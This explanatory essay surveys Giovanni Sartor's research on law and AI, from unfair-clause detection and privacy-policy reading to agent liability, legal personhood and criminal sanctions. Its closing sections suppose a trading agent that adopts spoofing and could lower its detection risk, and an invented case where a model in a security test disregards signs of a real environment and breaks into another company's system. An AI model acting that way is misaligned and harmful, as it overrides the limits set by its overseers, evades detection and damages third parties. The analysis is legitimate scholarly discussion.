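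The same results can also be read more favourably to the large language models. The word-based method from the original CLAUDETTE scored only 0.61 on this test, so Qwen-32B easily beat it without training on the full set of labels. (These averages are not comparable with the 2018 scores, which did not separate the categories.) All seven models were also small and freely available, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the team compressed them to fit on two ordinary graphics cards. Cheap models make sense for a consumer association, but these were far weaker than the leading systems of 2025, let alone those of December 2026. The study therefore does not show that language models in general are worse at this task.

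Other researchers have built on the project. *Text to Trust* (2025) uses CLAUDETTE's data to compare ways of adapting language models. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, extended the task to languages other than English, which matters because consumer bodies mostly work in their own languages. Other countries may also need different labels. *Predicting potentially unfair clauses in Chilean terms of services* (2025) sets out a new 20-class scheme for Chilean contracts.

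Sartor has also worked on summaries of court decisions. *The Summarization of Italian Tax-Law Decisions* (Fidelangeli, Galli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method they developed in the PRODIGIT project for summarising Italian tax judgments. The project tried both selecting key sentences and having language models, especially GPT-4, write new text. Tax judges and lawyers who evaluated early results found them satisfactory. This is encouraging, but a summary can read well and still omit the fact that a later case depends on. Prodigit is also the name of the public database of tax judgments that the finance ministry and the tax judges' governing council developed with €8 million of EU funding. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, tax professionals had asked for access so that both sides in a dispute could see the case law.

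### Longer privacy policies, read by machines

A short privacy policy leaves out much of what a company does with people's data, but almost nobody reads a long one. Lippi and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that reading every policy a person encounters online would take over 200 hours a year.

In *Make privacy policies longer and appoint LLM readers* (2025), Przemysław Pałka, Lagioia, Rūta Liepiņa, Lippi and Sartor argue that the dilemma exists only while the readers are human. They propose that the law require companies to publish complete and unambiguous policies, however long. People could then ask a language model about the points that matter to them, such as whether a shop passes on their address, and to whom. They drafted policies of this kind and tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 2 could answer questions about them.

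The technical part of the proposal is plausible. In a separate comparison, language models correctly answered 85.2% of questions about privacy policies, compared with 63.0% for 449 human users. Both did worse when the information was scattered or missing, and the models also had trouble with tables and references to other pages. These difficulties support the demand for better drafting as well as longer texts, since a model cannot reliably find information that a company has left vague.

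It is less certain that better answers would protect people. Lippi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that even consumers who read the terms can only accept them or go without the service. In their 2021 study for Parliament, Sartor, Lagioia and Galli saw the effort of reading as a weakness of disclosure. A language model could greatly reduce that effort, but it would not give users any power to negotiate. It also cannot determine from the policy alone whether the company does what the policy promises.

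The proposal may therefore be more useful to regulators and consumer associations than to individual users. These organizations could ask the same questions about thousands of policies, compare the answers and act against the worst policies.

### Enforcing the AI Act with AI

Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, apply similar reasoning to the AI Act. They say companies and authorities will struggle to apply the law by hand. Its binding rules are only the first of several layers, which also include technical standards, guidelines and voluntary codes. Many national and European bodies share supervision, and some countries have far more staff and expertise than others. The Act regulates AI but does not consider using it for enforcement.

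Micklitz and Sartor see five uses for such tools:

- testing AI systems, for instance to see whether they are equally accurate for different groups of people;
- drafting the technical documents that the Act requires, and finding the relevant facts in them;
- helping companies, authorities and the people affected to communicate, including by explaining individual decisions;
- comparing the facts about a system with the legal requirements;
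- detecting violations that people commit by means of AI, such as breaches of copyright.

The fourth use would combine the two parts of Sartor's work by using machine learning to extract the facts from the documents and formal rules to derive the legal result from them. Micklitz and Sartor call careful human control indispensable and argue that no statistical measure can fully capture fairness, because people disagree about what it is. They also warn that authorities must not depend on the companies they supervise for technology.

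Micklitz and Sartor make a strong case that help is needed, but they have less evidence that it would work. Their main example of a system that makes legal assessments is CLAUDETTE, which had an easier task. It looks for a few familiar kinds of clause in public contracts, and it learned from hundreds of labelled examples based on decades of consumer law. Under the AI Act, authorities will usually begin with documents written by the company, which Micklitz and Sartor recognise may not be truthful or complete. Software that only reads these documents could approve a well-documented system that works badly, so testing the systems matters more than checking the paperwork.

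There are also few decisions to learn from. Micklitz and Sartor say that machine learning would need a large collection of past cases, perhaps pooled from several authorities. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until authorities have decided a good number of cases, nobody can test an AI tool against their decisions the way Lippi and colleagues tested CLAUDETTE against lawyers' labels.

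Another response to weak national authorities is to move work to the EU level. Micklitz and Sartor doubt how far the EU treaties allow this, which is one reason they favour shared technology. But the European Commission's AI Office already has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and in November 2025 the Commission proposed that the office also supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The two approaches are compatible, since a central office would also have more documents than its staff could read.

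### What law may lose as code or data

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has taken the opposite approach to computable law. Her project COHUBICOL, short for "Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law", also had an ERC Advanced Grant. It studied what happens to legal protection when law no longer takes the form of text.

Hildebrandt sees the openness of written law as part of the protection it gives. Words such as "reasonable" or "good faith" need interpretation, so a person can argue that a rule does not apply to her or means something else, and a court has to consider the argument. Programmers who turn a rule into code must settle its meaning in advance, and the program then applies it automatically. Hildebrandt calls this code-driven law. She uses "data-driven law" for systems that predict or classify from past examples, which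 have a different weakness because they project earlier decisions onto new cases. She does not reject technology in law, but wants designers to preserve people's ability to contest what a system does.

Her concern about code applies most directly to CompuLaw's claim that law must work inside AI systems. Suppose a rental platform's software locks a tenant out as soon as a payment is late. The tenant may have a good legal excuse, but she can argue it only after she has been locked out. Sartor's logic can represent exceptions and counterarguments, which helps if the programmer foresaw the excuse or if someone can add it in time. But it does not by itself give the tenant a hearing before she is locked out.

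This objection applies much less to CLAUDETTE, since it only flags a clause, and the company can still defend the clause before an authority or a court. Hildebrandt's point about data does apply, because the labels record what a group of lawyers thought of certain clauses at a certain time. If the Court of Justice later accepts a kind of clause that the lawyers marked as potentially unfair, the program will keep flagging it until someone changes the labels and retrains it. Panarelli and colleagues list automatic updating for changes in legislation among the problems they still have to solve.

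## Who answers for harm done by AI agents

CLAUDETTE leaves every decision to a person. Sartor has also spent much of his career on software that acts without anyone approving each step, such as programs that order goods or trade shares. Such software raises the legal questions of who is bound by an act that no person specifically chose, and who pays if that act does harm.

### Software that makes contracts

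Sartor took up this question in *The Law of Electronic Agents* (2003) and in "Cognitive automata and the law" (2009), an article on electronic contracts. He thinks it can make sense to ascribe intentions to software. He returned to the idea with Novelli and Bongiovanni in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (2021).

Suppose a hotel uses a program to buy 500 chairs. The program compares offers, bargains and picks a supplier. The supplier's staff cannot see the code, but they can predict what the program will do by treating it as a buyer that wants chairs by Friday and knows a rival's price. Philosophers call this the intentional stance. It explains behaviour in terms of information and goals, and doesn't require the program to be conscious. We don't need such an explanation for a vending machine because it does the same thing every time.

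The legal effect of the program's actions depends on what other people can rely on. The supplier has to go by the intentions the program displays, whatever the hotel's manager had in mind when she switched it on. On this view, if the program accepts an offer, there is a contract, even though the manager never saw the offer. The contract gives rights and duties to the hotel, not to the program, because the program is not a legal person.

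This seems fair to the hotel, which chose to delegate the purchase and gets the chairs. Accidents are harder, because victims often never chose to deal with the software.

### Accidents with several causes

Sartor and Giuseppe Contissa worked on liability for automation in the ALIAS projects, which EUROCONTROL funded. In air traffic control, people and automated systems share the work, so an accident can have several causes.

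In an invented case, a program that recommends altitudes to an air traffic controller recommends a descent that puts two aircraft on converging courses. The controller accepts it, and passengers are hurt when the pilots swerve. Investigators find that the manufacturer left an error in the program, that the operator had received a correction but had not installed it, and that the controller had overlooked a warning on another screen. Ordinary law can deal with this case because the manufacturer is liable for a defective product, and the operator and the controller are liable for negligence. The passengers have someone to sue, though a court may struggle to divide the liability.

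In another version of this case, nobody is at fault. The program met every current standard, the operator maintained it properly, and the controller had no reason to doubt it. It made a mistake because that night's traffic was unlike anything in its training data. As Novelli and colleagues point out, a system that learns from statistics can make such mistakes while working properly, just as human experts do. If the law requires fault, the passengers get nothing. Making the operator pay regardless of fault may be too harsh, especially when the damage is unexpectedly large, and making the manufacturer pay may discourage innovation.

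One option is to put each program in its own company, whose assets would pay for any harm the program causes. But a separate company for every program could be expensive. Giving the program itself legal personality could serve the same purpose.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic personhood" for the most advanced robots. The Commission did not take up the idea.

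Novelli and colleagues distinguish two meanings of legal personality. In the thinner sense, which they call legal subjectivity, an entity has legal personality if at least one legal rule gives it a right or duty, or the chance to acquire one. Lawyers usually mean the general ability, which people and companies both have, to acquire economic rights and obligations such as those that come from contracts and accidents. In Italy, for example, an unborn child is a legal subject but not a legal person. Courts there have accepted claims for injuries before birth without giving the child a person's full legal position.

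A theory of legal personality also has to explain what qualifies an entity as a legal person, what rights and duties follow, and why the law connects the two. Rules of the kind Sartor and Prakken formalised can state the first two. For example, "if someone is a human being, she is a legal person" states a qualification, and "if she is a legal person, she can make contracts" states a consequence.

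The existing rules on legal persons are not enough to decide whether a legislature should add AI systems to the list. The legislature has to look at the purposes those rules serve, such as protecting the vulnerable or making business easier. Novelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between rules and the reasons behind them with an example from the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer, who imagined a society that follows the rules of chess as a religious ritual. The moves are the same as ours, but nobody wins or loses, because winning belongs to the wider practice of competitive games.

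For AI, these purposes lead to different conclusions about legal personality. Some systems can reason about their tasks and take part in commerce, which counts in favour, but according to the article they lack sentience, which counts against. No single property is enough, and a status that suits trading software may not suit a care robot.

Novelli and colleagues therefore give no general answer on whether AI systems should have legal personality. They think courts should not grant it in general form by reinterpreting existing law, because AI is too unlike existing legal persons and the choice is political. Legislators could instead create a limited status for systems that meet standards of safety, reliability and transparency. The law might recognise the contracts these systems make and cap what their users owe. If users' liability for both contracts and accidents ended up limited to the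 money they had committed to a system, that system would be close to having full legal personality.

The cap on liability is the main weakness. If the air traffic program had a €10 million fund and the injuries cost €50 million, the passengers would bear most of the loss, even though the operator might have been able to pay.

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor report a similar worry in *AI as Legal Persons*. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in 2017 that legal personality for AI could let manufacturers and developers escape responsibility for what their systems do. Companies can also protect the people behind them from liability, but courts sometimes disregard that protection and hold the people who control the company liable. Company law also has a benefit to weigh against this risk, because it lets people pool money for a joint venture. Such a shared purpose is harder to find among the people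 involved with an AI system.

In reply, Novelli (2022) argues in his doctoral thesis, *AI and legal personhood*, that personality might allocate risks and social costs efficiently. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports an argument that it would strengthen liability, because a victim could deal with one defendant instead of a chain of companies around the world. However, a single defendant is useful only if it can pay. The law would have to require a large enough fund or insurance, and it could require the same insurance of the operator without creating a new legal person. An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended roughly this second approach, with liability without fault for high-risk systems and compulsory insurance to help victims. That seems the better solution for accidents.

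Mocanu, a legal theorist, supports the gradual side of Sartor's position more than the cap. She sees legal personality as a matter of degree, so an entity can be a person for some purposes only. She builds on partial legal capacity, a German idea that covers cases such as a company still being formed. Under her approach, the law would give a system only the rights and duties its function justifies, so nobody would have to explain why a purchasing program lacks the rights of a worker or a citizen.

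### What drives the debate

Novelli and colleagues also attribute the rise and fall of interest in AI personality to two influences, legal theory and technology. On the "singularist" view, a single right or duty makes an entity a person, so scholars ask whether AI deserves some particular protection, as animals do. On the "cluster" view, a person holds a large bundle of rights and duties, so they compare AI with adults and companies. Scholars discuss broad bundles of rights when optimism about the technology is high, and retreat to narrow bundles in sceptical periods.

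A version of the chapter written with the legal theorist Gunther Teubner (Novelli, Floridi and colleagues, 2024) adds a third influence, the part AI actually plays in social institutions. In a later version of the argument in the *Journal of Law and Society*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor describe long stable periods that end in rapid shifts when these influences converge. Neighbouring laws and court precedents affect how deep a shift goes and how long it lasts.

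Novelli and colleagues expect little change soon in the legal status of AI. EU law treats AI as a product, and its rules on safety, data and liability reinforce one another. Courts are also unlikely to act alone. The chapter cites Nadia Banteka's study of American cases, in which the most common condition for recognising an artificial person was a basis in statute (45%). The second most common was the right to sue and be sued (15%), which is circular because that right normally comes from being a person. Novelli and colleagues think AI systems would first have to exercise rights and fill social roles in practice for a long time, as corporations did.

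The technological part of this forecast has proved inaccurate. The chapter predicted that AI's rapid gains would soon level off and forecast no major technological shift in the near term. By December 2026, AI agents were doing long and difficult work that few people had expected so soon. If Novelli and colleagues are right about what drives the debate, these advances should reopen it, even if EU law stays the same.

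### Crimes without a guilty person

Compensation may not be enough when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lagioia and Sartor (2019) examined AI systems under criminal law. In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) focus on cases where no human is criminally responsible.

Their main example is a trading program whose only goal is profit. It discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders in order to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Four conditions make this a hard AI crime:

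- The system chooses its own means to a goal, even if people set the goal.
- No human takes part in its decisions.
- The humans behind it did not intend the crime and could not reasonably have foreseen it.
- If the crime requires a particular intention, the system acted with that intention.

The fourth condition matters because placing and cancelling orders is a crime only when the trader intended from the start to cancel. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a program can have this intention in the sense the law requires, since it selects spoofing as a means to profit.

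After the 2010 "flash crash" in American stock markets, investigators traced a spoofing program to Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain. He could be prosecuted because he had chosen the strategy himself.

In a hard case, the program's owner had no guilty mind, and punishing her would abandon the principle that criminal punishment requires blame. The program may have acted intentionally, but it cannot respond to moral reasons, and neither can a small child, whom the law does not punish even for intentional acts. Some countries could prosecute the company that supplied the program, but others, such as Germany, have long doubted that a company can be guilty of a crime. Civil damages remain possible, but a program will count them as a business expense if the profit is larger.

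Nerantzi and Sartor propose deterring the machine instead of looking for someone to blame. They take the method from economists such as Gary Becker, who described criminals as people who compare the expected gains and losses of a crime. Applied to people, this approach is doubtful because they often miscalculate and have a right not to be used merely as a warning to others. Neither problem arises with a program designed to maximise expected value, which has no moral rights and will take a sanction into account if its calculations include it.

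In their example, spoofing earns 10 units, or 8 if the authorities detect it, because detection damages reputation. The chance of detection is 20%. Honest trading earns 2 units.

| Choice | If detected (20%) | If not detected (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Spoofing, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Honest trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The program spoofs when there is no sanction but trades honestly when the sanction is 100. On these figures, any sanction above 38 would be enough. Nerantzi and Sartor want the sanction to wipe out the gain but not to be unlimited, because the authorities may accuse the wrong system and it may be right to break a rule in an emergency.

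Nerantzi and Sartor accept that programmers could forbid spoofing outright. They call a system that treats the law as binding a *machina legalis*, and a purely self-interested one a *machina economicissima*. But they think the second may be simpler to build, because it needs only one mechanism for both profit and law. It can also handle private law, which sometimes lets a party break a contract and pay damages when that is more efficient. These are reasons of convenience, and they carry little weight for serious crimes. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest a hybrid that would treat homicide as absolutely forbidden and lesser crimes as very expensive.

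Their calculation also assumes that the program can predict the chance of detection but cannot change it. A capable agent might be able to lower that chance, and the sanction would give it a reason to do so. If it cut the risk from 20% to 5%, spoofing would be worth 4.9 even with the sanction of 100, and the program would choose spoofing over honest trading.

It is also unclear who pays the penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor say that users might ultimately pay civil sanctions whether or not they were at fault. If users also had to pay a penalty of 100 on that basis, an innocent person would lose far more than the program gained, which would bring back much of the unfairness Nerantzi and Sartor wanted to avoid. If nobody pays and the 100 is only a number in the program's code, the penalty is a design requirement, much like a ban on spoofing.

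The most useful part of the proposal may be its design requirement that anyone who deploys such an agent include a compliance mechanism of one kind or the other, where the technology exists. In 2024 Nerantzi and Sartor left open whether failing to do so should be a crime. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law would make it one, and would punish only the people who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly to an agent. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) returned to the gap in criminal liability in a chapter, *Crimes without criminals*.

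Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged that agents of the kind they describe were still rare and mostly in laboratories. Agents have since become common, but those built on language models usually have no explicit table of values in which a programmer could enter a fine. Developers would have to train these agents to respond to sanctions and then test whether they did.

### An illustration: a security test that goes wrong

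The definition can be hard to apply, as an invented case (not Sartor's own) shows. A developer tests whether its AI model can break into computer systems. The testers tell the model it is in a simulation, but a set-up mistake has connected it to the internet. The model disregards several signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into another company's system.

The first condition is met, since the model chooses its own means to a goal set by people. The second is met if nobody is approving its steps. The third is doubtful. The testers do not intend to attack a real company, but they have asked the model to attack something, and a court might find that they should have foreseen the danger of a faulty connection. If it found them criminally negligent, the case would not be a hard AI crime.

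The model's own intention is also uncertain, because it means to break into a system but may not believe that the system is real and belongs to someone else. Nerantzi and Sartor's argument relies on direct intent, which requires awareness of the harmful result, whereas ignoring signs of danger is closer to recklessness.

Deterrence would work badly here too. In the trading example, a sanction of 100 with a 20% chance of detection is an expected penalty of 20. If the agent assigns only a 10% probability to its surroundings being real, the expected penalty falls to 2, less than the 7.6 units that spoofing gains over honest trading. A ban on attacking real companies would have the same weakness, because the agent would not treat it as applying. A duty on the testers to check the connection before starting would not depend on whether the model treated its surroundings as real.
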